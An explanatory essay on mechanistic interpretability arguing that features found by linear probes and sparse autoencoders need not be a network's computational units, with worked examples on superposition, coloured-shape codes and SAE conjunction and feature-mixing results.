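# Why human-interpretable features need not be the computational primitives of a network

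## Features, codes and units of computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn trained neural networks back into algorithms that people can follow. Training sets a network's weights automatically, often billions of them, and the network's state on any input is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Much of the work therefore consists of splitting that state into parts and naming them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many successes of this kind. For example, researchers found a part of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it shifted the model's output towards the bridge.

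A *unit of computation*, or computational primitive, is a variable or component that the network's later steps use as a single piece. A part of the network can have a good name without being a unit of computation, because people usually name a part by looking at the inputs that activate it. Whether later steps use it as a single piece depends on the later weights, and a list of inputs contains no information about those weights.

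The word *feature* causes some confusion because it can mean either a property of the input, such as being written in French, or an intermediate variable that the network computes. Lee and colleagues use the word broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several working definitions and loosely used one of them, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would represent with its own neuron.

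### Activations and directions

A network processes an input in layers. A typical layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The *activations* of a layer are the numbers it produces for a given input. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, so there are directions in the activations. A single neuron is the direction along one coordinate axis.

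According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode features as directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector as

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m ,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. If the directions lie nearly at right angles to one another, an inner product recovers each strength: $a_i \approx \langle x, v_i \rangle$. The classic illustration is the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

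Plenty of evidence supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the stronger version, that all features are directions. *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (Smith, 2024) examines an even stronger claim, that every mechanism in a network breaks down into directions that each have a specific function.

Even the question of which directions matter can't be answered from the layer alone. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word vectors. Multiplying all the vectors by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, changes the coordinates but not what the network computes. The individual coordinates of such a layer therefore have no special status. In a layer with a ReLU they do, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, but that does not guarantee that any feature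 lines up with one.

### Superposition

An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. Networks can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in toy models, networks small enough that researchers know what goes in and can inspect everything inside. Each model had to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ through a narrower layer and rebuild it on the other side:

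$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

The model had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features. When many features were active at once, it kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that most were zero on any one input, the model began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with pairs in exactly opposite directions.

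Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case by hand. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ then reads out $f_1$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ reads out $f_2$. The readout fails only when both features are 1, because they cancel and both are read as 0. At $p = 0.05$ this happens on one input in 400, and the readout accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature.

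Without the ReLU, the result is much worse. The squared correlation between $f_1$ and $f_1 - f_2$ is one half for every value of $p$, so even when collisions are rare, no linear function of $f_1 - f_2$ can explain more than half the variance in $f_1$. A claim that a layer "contains" two features is therefore incomplete unless one specifies what kind of readout is used to recover them.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. It is also the main reason researchers moved from studying single neurons to studying directions.

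### Linear probes

The simplest way to test whether a layer carries information about a property of the input is to fit a *linear probe*. A researcher labels a set of inputs, for example as French or not French, records the layer's activations $x$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive for one label and negative for the other. If the probe classifies new inputs accurately, the property is linearly readable at that layer.

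Whether a probe finds a property can depend on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but a researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of it.

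A low score is also weak evidence of absence because a linear probe may fail to recover information that is present. In the example with two features in one number, a linear probe does badly on information that a single ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

High probe scores also need careful interpretation, because a probe will detect information even if no later step in the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold such information, left over from earlier processing.

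### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, draws up its own list. It is a small network whose task is to rebuild the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the *dictionary*. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set it out in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list of coefficients, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

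$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\mathrm{enc}} x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\mathrm{dec}} f(x) + b^{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function, so no coefficient is negative and many are zero. Each column of $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. A *latent* is a dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation on each input. The separate word is useful because it leaves open whether the entry matches anything the network itself uses.

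Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The function $S$ penalises the use of many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours sparsity over reconstruction quality. Ideally $S$ would be the number of active latents, called L0, but that count changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for training. The original design used the sum of the activations, L1, instead.

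The L1 penalty pushes activations below their proper size. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction could also shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers fix the length of the directions at 1. Later designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input.

After training, a researcher reads the inputs that activate a latent and gives the latent a name. Many latents are easy to name, which is the method's main attraction.

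The standard SAE loss contains only $x$, its reconstruction and the latent activations, with no term for what the next layer does with $x$. If two networks produced identical activations at some layer but used them in entirely different ways afterwards, an SAE trained on that layer would come out the same for both. The sparsity penalty is also lower for a single "blue square" latent than for separate "blue" and "square" latents active together. Some newer variants do train on the reconstruction's effect on the network's output.

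### What would count as a unit

Several researchers have tried to define what they hope such tools will find. Till (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, roughly defines a true feature as a direction at a hidden layer that meets three conditions. It is *monosemantic*, meaning that it encodes one reasonably clean quantity, such as the network's confidence that a concept is present. It has a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the output in a way people can understand. It is also *atomic*, meaning that it is not a mixture of simpler true features. Till includes the last condition because a mixture of two true features may meet the first two.

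Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if the set as a whole is unique (no rival version exists), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic. They describe such units as hypothetical building blocks of a language model's computation, and they are unsure whether any exist.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, distinguish "features of the model" from "features of the activations". The features of the model are defined using a graph of the whole network, in which each node is a feature and each edge shows that one feature helps to compute another. They are the features given by whichever decomposition makes this graph as simple as possible, with the fewest edges and with separate modules for separate jobs. The features of the activations are those that give the shortest description of the activations at a given layer. An SAE is designed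 to find something close to the features of the activations.

These definitions give different results in practice. Till's causal condition is the easiest to test because it needs only one direction and an intervention, but it is too permissive. Suppose a later layer reads along a direction $u$, and a researcher pushes the activations along another direction $v$ whose cosine with $u$ is 0.9. The later layer receives 90 per cent of the push. The output changes as expected, so $v$ appears to pass the test even though no part of the network reads along it. Chughtai and Bushnaq raised this problem when a reader suggested that steering a network was a sufficient test.

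Uniqueness, completeness and atomicity do not depend on how the network uses a dictionary's units. A dictionary could in principle meet all three conditions for one layer's activations while the next layer divided the same space differently. Leask and colleagues clearly want units that explain what the network does, but the formal conditions do not guarantee that the units will do so.

Requiring features to be atomic can conflict with choosing the units that give the simplest graph, and this conflict is unresolved. Suppose a network stores "blue" and "square" as separate directions, but its later layers respond only to the two together. The direction for "blue square" is the sum of two simpler ones, so it fails the atomicity conditions of Till and of Leask and colleagues. The simplest graph might still have a single node for blue squares, because no later step uses blue or square separately.

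Only Till's definition requires anything like a meaning that people could put into words. The simplest graph of a network may have nodes that nobody can name. The graph definition seems to come closest to describing what a network computes with, since it is the only one that includes how the parts compute one another. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can search through every decomposition of a large network, and which graph counts as simplest depends on how one weighs nodes against edges.

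### Coloured shapes

A small example with coloured shapes shows why this matters. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used it in *Local vs. Distributed Coding* (1989) to illustrate ways neurons might represent objects, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) retells it for artificial networks. The example has four colours and four shapes, which make 16 objects, and neurons that are either on or off.

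In a *local code*, every object has its own neuron, such as one for red circles and another for red squares. A *compositional code* has one neuron per colour and one per shape, so a red circle activates the "red" and "circle" neurons. A *dense code* numbers the objects from 0 to 15 and represents each number in binary with four neurons.

| Code | Neurons for 16 objects | Neurons on for one object | What one later neuron can pick out |
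|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | Any set of objects |
| Compositional | 8 | 2 | Any colour, any shape, any single object, but not every mixture |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets |

The last column assumes that a later neuron fires if a weighted sum of the neurons below it passes a threshold.

A probe for "red" on the local code can give weight 1 to each of the four neurons for red objects and weight 0 to the other twelve, with a threshold of one half. This probe is always right, but the layer has no unit for red. Each of the four neurons represents a single object, and the probe groups them. Olah concludes that we should not describe this code as having a "red" feature, although probing for one would be perfectly sensible.

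The compositional code does have a unit for red, and it pays for it with a loss of flexibility. Suppose a later neuron has to fire for red circles and blue squares, and stay silent for red squares and blue circles. Write $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ for its weights on the red, blue, circle and square neurons, and $t$ for its threshold. It needs

$$r + c > t, \qquad b + s > t, \qquad r + s \le t, \qquad b + c \le t .$$

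Adding the first pair gives $r + b + c + s > 2t$, and adding the second pair gives $r + b + c + s \le 2t$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. With the local code, weights of 1 on the neurons for red circles and blue squares and 0 on the rest solve the task.

The proof also holds if colours and shapes are arbitrary directions in the activations rather than individual neurons, with $r$ standing for the inner product of the later neuron's weights with the direction for red, and likewise for the others. It requires only that the vector for each object is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Red circle plus blue square is then the same vector as red square plus blue circle. A compositional layer that represents two objects at once by adding their vectors therefore cannot record which colour goes with which shape, whereas the local code can.

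A network with a compositional layer can still carry out the task if it has another layer after it. That next layer can give each conjunction its own neuron, with one that fires only when "red" and "circle" are both on and another that does the same for "blue" and "square". The following step can then combine them.

The dense code is hard to place on the usual scale of more or less "distributed" codes. It can spread an object over more neurons than the compositional code does, but according to Olah it treats each colour-shape pair as a separate item, as the local code does. Both the compositional and dense codes need fewer neurons than the local code, the first because its parts combine and the second because it uses superposition. Olah argues that these two strategies compete for the same capacity. For example, eight on-off neurons can represent either eight features that occur in any combination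 or up to 256 items that occur one at a time.

Thorpe's remaining code mixes the two: colours share one group of neurons, and shapes share another. Neurons A and B together might represent green, and D and E together might represent square. No single neuron represents one colour or shape, so the natural parts are directions. Researchers built SAEs for this situation.

### Readable and used

The local code shows that a property can be perfectly readable without having its own unit. Finding out whether the network uses the property requires looking at the next layer.

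With only four objects, in the order red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square, a red circle is the vector $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Two networks share this layer but have different output neurons. In network A the output neuron has weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and fires for anything red. In network B it has weights $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ and fires for red circles and blue squares. The layer's activations are identical in both networks, so a probe for colour scores 100 per cent in each. If the component of the activations along $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, the contrast between red and blue, is deleted, the output neuron of network A receives one half from every object and no longer distinguishes between them. The output neuron of network B still receives 1, 0, 0 and 1. Network A therefore uses the colour component to compute its output and network B does not, although an observer can read colour from the original activations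 of both.

*Grandmother Cells: Much Ado About Nothing* (2023) describes a more everyday case. A machine takes in a person's heart rate and other measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output learns in the same way as the others but is connected only to a small light, which turns red for pie, green for salad and so on. Anyone watching the light can tell what the machine will serve, but removing the bulb would not change the meal.

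Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively. They decomposed the activations with an SAE of 16,384 latents, then ranked the latents by how closely their directions aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 200 latents in the two rankings had 22 in common, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

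Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing an equal number from the probe's list alone flipped 6 per cent, and removing random latents flipped 1 per cent.

The contrast is real but less stark than those figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12 per cent for shared latents and 8.5 per cent for those on the probe's list alone. Their measure of alignment also ignores how strongly a latent fires, so some latents on the probe's list may have had little effect because they were mostly inactive. When the selection took activity into account, the rate was 17.6 per cent. The experiment also uses SAE latents as its components, so it cannot settle whether the latents themselves are units of computation.

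Activations can also affect a network's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Those activations may have held the count in a form the probes could not decode, or they may have carried another variable on which the count depended. The swap alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

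Wattenberg and Viégas suggest why a direction that predicts a property in a language model might be less useful for controlling it. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous word's activations to those of each word. A property such as toxicity then has two directions, one for the current word and one for the previous word. A probe may find the previous-word direction because it predicts well, while later layers give more weight to the current-word direction. Subtracting the probe's direction would then affect the model's output less than expected. The case is hypothetical, but it matches reports that the best direction for predicting a behaviour is often a poor one for changing it.

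Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength. The claim that some decoder can read a feature is near the bottom of their scale. Claims that interventions on the feature change behaviour through the expected pathway rank higher. The strongest claim is *mechanistic faithfulness*, which means that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what happens in situations it was not fitted to. A probe, or an SAE that reconstructs activations well, supports only the weaker claims.

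Chughtai and Bushnaq make this argument against SAEs in particular. A layer's activations may split neatly into colour and shape, while later layers still use whole coloured shapes because that suits their task. The reverse can also happen. Training an SAE on one layer's activations cannot show which is the case.

One reader of their post objected that an SAE of this kind would still have found the right features, only broken down differently from the way the network uses them. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that this argument would equally justify describing the network neuron by neuron, since every feature is some combination of neurons, and that a decomposition is meant to improve on that description. The reader called this a fair point but argued that the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" was moot, because a network does not use human concepts in any case and the influence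 of "red" on a later variable is just the combined influence of "red square" and "red circle".

The coloured shapes show how the choice of units can lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose an SAE trained on a compositional layer learns one latent per coloured shape. Someone who takes those latents for the network's units will expect a single neuron in the next layer to be able to pick out red circles and blue squares, but the four inequalities show that no single neuron can.

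## Blue squares: why a sparse dictionary learns common conjunctions

The sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn one latent per coloured shape even when the layer stores colour and shape separately. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1, and an input contains both features with strength $A$. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation vector exactly with an activation of $A$ each, which adds $2A$ to the L1 sum. A single latent pointing along the diagonal between the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, but with an activation of only $\sqrt{2}A \approx 1.41A$, the vector's length by Pythagoras' theorem. The penalty is therefore 29 per cent lower with the single latent.

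Counting active latents also favours conjunctions. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with a separate latent for each colour and each shape has 6 latents, 2 of which are active on any input. A dictionary with a *conjunction latent* for every pair, which fires only when both of its parts are present, has 9 latents, but only 1 is active on any input. The sparser code needs a wider dictionary here, and the gap grows quickly. 100 colours and 100 shapes would take 200 separate latents or 10,000 conjunction latents. With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have 4 latents.

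### Three features and three latents

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Find "True Features"?*, Till considered a layer with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, the SAE would learn one latent per feature. Till argued that training may instead produce one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, leaving none for feature 3.

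We can use the loss to work out when this happens. Suppose the three directions are at right angles to each other, every feature has strength 1 when present, and feature 3 occurs only by itself.

| Input | L1 with one latent per feature | L1 with a conjunction latent | Squared error with a conjunction latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or 2 alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 together | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |
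| Feature 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Write $p_{12}$ for the share of inputs with the pair and $p_3$ for the share with feature 3. The conjunction latent saves $\lambda(2-\sqrt{2})$ on every pair. On every input with feature 3 it costs an error of 1, less the penalty $\lambda$ that a latent for feature 3 would have added. If we ignore the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, the dictionary with the conjunction latent has the lower loss when

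$$\lambda\,(2-\sqrt{2})\;p_{12} \;>\; (1-\lambda)\;p_3 .$$

The pair has to be 4 times as common as feature 3 at $\lambda = 0.3$, about 15 times at $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 170 times at $\lambda = 0.01$. Lowering the penalty therefore protects rare features, but it also weakens the pressure towards sparse codes, which was the point of the method. Till doubted that any value of $\lambda$ would avoid both problems.

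The dictionary is missing a feature, and its third latent is also easy to misinterpret. A researcher who reads the inputs that activate this latent will find a clear pattern and give it a sensible name, but nothing in those inputs shows that it is a compound of two others.

### What the encoder has to do

The saving disappears if all three latents fire when features 1 and 2 occur together, so the encoder has to silence the two single-feature latents on those inputs. Till noted that this takes negative (inhibitory) weights and suitable biases, and a reader of the post sketched an encoder of this kind. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the strengths of the two features, three latents that work are

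$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad \sqrt{2}\;\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

When only feature 1 is present, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and only the first latent fires. When both features are present, the first two latents cancel to zero and the third has an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, as required. The bias of $-1$ keeps the third latent at zero when only one feature is present.

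This arrangement works only if the features' strengths are fixed. If feature 1 occurs alone with strength 2, the third latent fires even though feature 2 is absent, and the SAE reconstructs three units of feature 1 and one of feature 2.

No other choice of weights solves the problem exactly. Suppose the conjunction latent has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $b$, and both features have strength $A$, which varies from input to input. For the latent alone to reconstruct the pair, $(w_1 + w_2)A + b = \sqrt{2}A$ must hold for every $A$ in the range, so $b = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 = \sqrt{2}$. But the latent must also output zero when either feature occurs alone, which requires $w_1 \le 0$ and $w_2 \le 0$, so the weights cannot sum to $\sqrt{2}$. A standard SAE can therefore only approximate the ideal conjunction code when strengths vary, and its advantage in such cases is smaller than the table above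 shows.

### Wider dictionaries

Adding a fourth latent would presumably fix this by giving feature 3 its own direction, as long as features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportions. If the proportions vary, the extra latent could instead represent a second mixture of features 1 and 2.

When feature 1 has strength 2 and feature 2 has strength 1, separate latents give an L1 norm of 3. Using the existing conjunction latent together with the latent for feature 1 reduces this to $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$. A new latent pointing straight at the mixture would give a much smaller further reduction, to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, inputs with this mixture would have to be about 50 times as common as feature 3 before the fourth latent reduced the loss more by representing the mixture than by representing feature 3.

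These diminishing returns make the problem milder than a list of possible mixtures suggests. But frequencies in language differ by far more than a factor of 50, and a real layer has many pairs of common features. A thousand features have almost half a million pairs. Till pointed out that even if a dictionary were wide enough to hold the common conjunctions and all the rare features, the individual features would be hard to find among conjunctions with only slightly different meanings. Till offered this as an explanation of feature splitting in language models, in which several narrower latents replace one latent as the dictionary grows.

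A reader of the post argued that, with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly by using one latent per input, but would capture none of the structure in the data. Till largely agreed, but doubted that a one-layer encoder could keep neighbouring latents from activating. The reader still thought it better to split features too much than too little, since researchers can trace a computation through the pieces. That is a reasonable defence of conjunction latents as a working tool, but it does not help with a rare feature that the dictionary has left out.

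### When separate latents are sparser

Learning conjunctions does not always reduce the number of active latents in an SAE. Bushnaq gave a counterexample in the discussion of the post he wrote with Chughtai. Suppose $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once. If the SAE has a separate latent for each colour and each shape, $2k$ latents are active. If it instead has a latent for each conjunction, which fires whenever both of its parts are present, $k^2$ are active. Conjunctions therefore need fewer active latents when $k = 1$ (1 against 2), the same number when $k = 2$ (4 each), and more when $k$ is 3 or higher (9 against 6 at $k = 3$).

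The reversal applies to L0 but not to L1. If every feature has strength 1, each of the $k^2$ conjunction latents needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}/k$, because $k$ latents contribute to each colour and each shape. Their activations add up to $\sqrt{2}k$, which is less than the total of $2k$ for separate colour and shape latents, for every $k$. An SAE with an L1 penalty could therefore still favour conjunctions on data where a limit on the number of active latents would favour separate latents.

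The L0 count also has a loophole, because an encoder that matched each colour with a single shape would need only $k$ conjunction latents. But a red circle plus a blue square is the same vector as a red square plus a blue circle, so the matching would be arbitrary and the latents would have no stable meaning.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make a more general case for separate latents. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the sight. This one word is enough until the person sees a tree on its own. Describing that tree takes "sidewalktree" plus a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk.

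The lone tree has an L1 penalty of $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$ with the two invented words and 1 with a latent for trees. For the tree with a pavement, the penalties are 1.41 and 2 respectively. The invented words therefore give a lower average penalty only if more than about 71 per cent of the trees come with a pavement. This threshold doesn't apply to Till's example, which drops another feature to make room for a third latent for the lone feature.

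Peng and colleagues assume that a layer's activations are sums of a few *atomic features* from a very long list. They prove that a dictionary too small for the whole list still recovers the most common features if its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The dictionary is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a certain multiple of the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in it.

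The proof requires that, for any two features, each occurs reasonably often without the other, and that feature strengths vary freely. The limit on active latents must also match the number of features present. When two features nearly always occur together, Peng and colleagues expect a small dictionary to merge them into what they call a molecule, so they agree with Till about that case.

A more important assumption here is that the theorem compares only dictionaries in which no small group of latents is linearly dependent, where "small" means up to twice the number that can be active at once. Till's dictionary violates this assumption as soon as two latents can be active together, because $\sqrt{2}$ times the conjunction latent equals the sum of the other two. The full set of coloured shapes violates it too. Because the theorem excludes such dictionaries, it does not show that training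 avoids them.

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, using activations from two models that turn text into vectors. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. The dictionaries therefore share something that does not depend on the particular text, but it need not be atomic features. Two collections of English could share common conjunctions, which would match too. The main results also count two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, so "blue" would match an equal mixture of "blue" and "square", with a cosine of 0.707.

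### A test in two dimensions

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*, tested Till's argument on the smallest possible case. They used two sets of two features, which we can think of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one feature from each set, all four pairs were equally common, and feature strengths ranged from 0 to 1. In one dataset, the colour and shape in each input had equal strengths, while in the other their strengths were independent.

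The researchers first trained a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress the four feature values into two hidden dimensions. The network placed the two colours in opposite directions along one line and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. A dictionary of the ground-truth features, which the researchers had built in, would therefore look like a plus sign, and a dictionary of conjunctions would look like that plus sign rotated by 45 degrees.

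Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two hidden dimensions, with five learning rates and five values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 1, and five SAEs for each combination. With equal strengths, only one combination produced a mostly correct dictionary. With independent strengths, the SAEs learned the conjunctions even more cleanly. A few SAEs with high learning rates and low penalties found the ground-truth features, but others with the same settings reached a lower loss by learning conjunctions.

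They also tried a remedy Till had proposed, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. In the example with three latents, this penalty would discourage the conjunction latent, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two. The penalty failed in the toy model because it depends only on the angles between latents. These angles are the same in both crosses, so turning the dictionary by 45 degrees does not change the penalty.

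A version that used the absolute value of the cosine did worse. It treats opposite directions the same as identical ones, and some SAEs ended up with two latents pointing the same way. To reach a useful position, one of them would have had to pass through a point at 45 degrees to two of the other latents and 135 degrees to the third, where the sum of its absolute cosines would have been 2.12, up from 1.

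This remedy is at a disadvantage in two dimensions, where four directions can't all be at right angles. A reader of Till's post had tried a similar penalty on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and the number of active latents rose from about 17 to 18. The reader did not establish whether the new latents were any closer to single features.

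In the runs described so far, no input contained a colour without a shape. Anders and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on data in which 75 per cent of inputs had a single feature. More of the SAEs found the ground-truth features, but many still did not, and no learning rate or penalty reliably led them to do so.

### Which features did the data contain?

Two readers questioned whether the SAEs had made a mistake. One pointed out that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and that the SAEs' training data didn't show which pair the builders had chosen. This reader considered the SAEs successful because they had found four directions that covered the plane. The other argued that the diagonals were the principal components of the data, and that latents along them could reconstruct the data with smaller activations.

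Anders accepted the criticism that every point in the dataset with equal strengths lies on a diagonal, so the features in the data were not the ones the builders had intended. But he did not accept that the choice of axes was unimportant in general. He did not know how a researcher would recover a language model's feature for the word "the" from an SAE that had learned only latents for "the" in several different contexts.

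The remark about principal components is not quite right, because both datasets have the same variance in every direction and so neither has preferred principal components. The point about smaller activations is correct, as we can check by computing the average L1 penalty, assuming exact reconstruction and directions of length 1.

Suppose an input contains two features with strengths $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is the larger. With separate latents, the sparsity penalty is $a + b$. The two nearest diagonal latents have activations $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, so their penalty is $\sqrt{2}\,a$. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, $a + b$ averages 1 and $a$ averages $2/3$, so the average penalty is 1 with separate latents and $\sqrt{2} \times 2/3 \approx 0.94$ with diagonal latents. When only one feature is present, the average penalty is 0.5 with its own latent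 and 0.71 with diagonal latents.

| Data | Average L1, separate latents | Average L1, diagonal latents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Conjunctions give a lower loss in the first two datasets. In the second, the margin is only 6 per cent, and it exists only for L1 because both dictionaries use two latents on almost every input. The diagonal latents in that dataset are also only loosely conjunctions. Most inputs activate two of them, so a latent for blue squares also fires on many blue circles.

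When 75 per cent of inputs have a single feature, the order reverses and separate latents have a lower L1 penalty than conjunctions. The switch happens at about 22 per cent. The L1 objective therefore cannot by itself explain why SAEs still learned conjunctions on that data. Simple ReLU encoders without biases can produce either dictionary's activations exactly, so a limitation of the encoder doesn't explain it either.

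In the comments on the experiment, Till noticed that many SAEs had missed the best solution even with equal strengths, where the diagonals are clearly optimal, and suspected that such tiny SAEs got stuck in poor solutions during training. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often in preliminary runs.

The two-by-two case is also unusually favourable to conjunctions because it has as many pairs as features. With $n$ features in each set, each pair occurs in one of every $n^2$ inputs, and each feature in one of every $n$. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the separate features when $n$ is large. A reader pointed them to an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, which used many more features and dimensions and recovered the ground-truth features under some settings. How SAEs behave when a few features in a large set are very strongly correlated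 remained an open question.

### Too few active latents

Correlations between features cause trouble even without an L1 penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used BatchTopK SAEs, which set L0 directly by keeping a fixed average number of latents active. Their first toy model had five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present on 40 per cent of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise independent.

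An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature. When the researchers made the correlations negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of the first feature.

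A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the first feature is present on 40 per cent of all inputs but on 60 per cent of those with the second feature. Suppose also that the limit on active latents prevents the first feature's own latent from firing. The decoder's bias can supply the average, 0.4. On inputs with the second feature, the best guess is 0.6, so adding 0.2 of the first feature to the second feature's latent lowers the expected squared error from 0.28 to 0.24. If the first feature were present on only 20 per cent of those inputs, the best adjustment would be $-0.2$, and if the two features were uncorrelated, it would be zero.

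Unlike in Till's mechanism, where the SAE reconstructs common pairs perfectly and combines features to lower the sparsity penalty, the SAE here cannot represent everything that is present and mixes features to reduce the error. The mixing is also less tidy than in a "blue square" latent, since a latent for "blue" may contain a little of every feature that tends to accompany blue things and a negative amount of every feature that tends not to.

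In a larger toy model, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 11 active, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct features. With an L0 of 18 many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. Yet these mixtures reconstructed the data with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the ground-truth dictionary limited to the same L0. Researchers who compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as many do, would have rejected the correct dictionary.

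The training objective itself causes the mixing when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent leads away from it. The mixing is also hard to undo by raising L0 later. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end.

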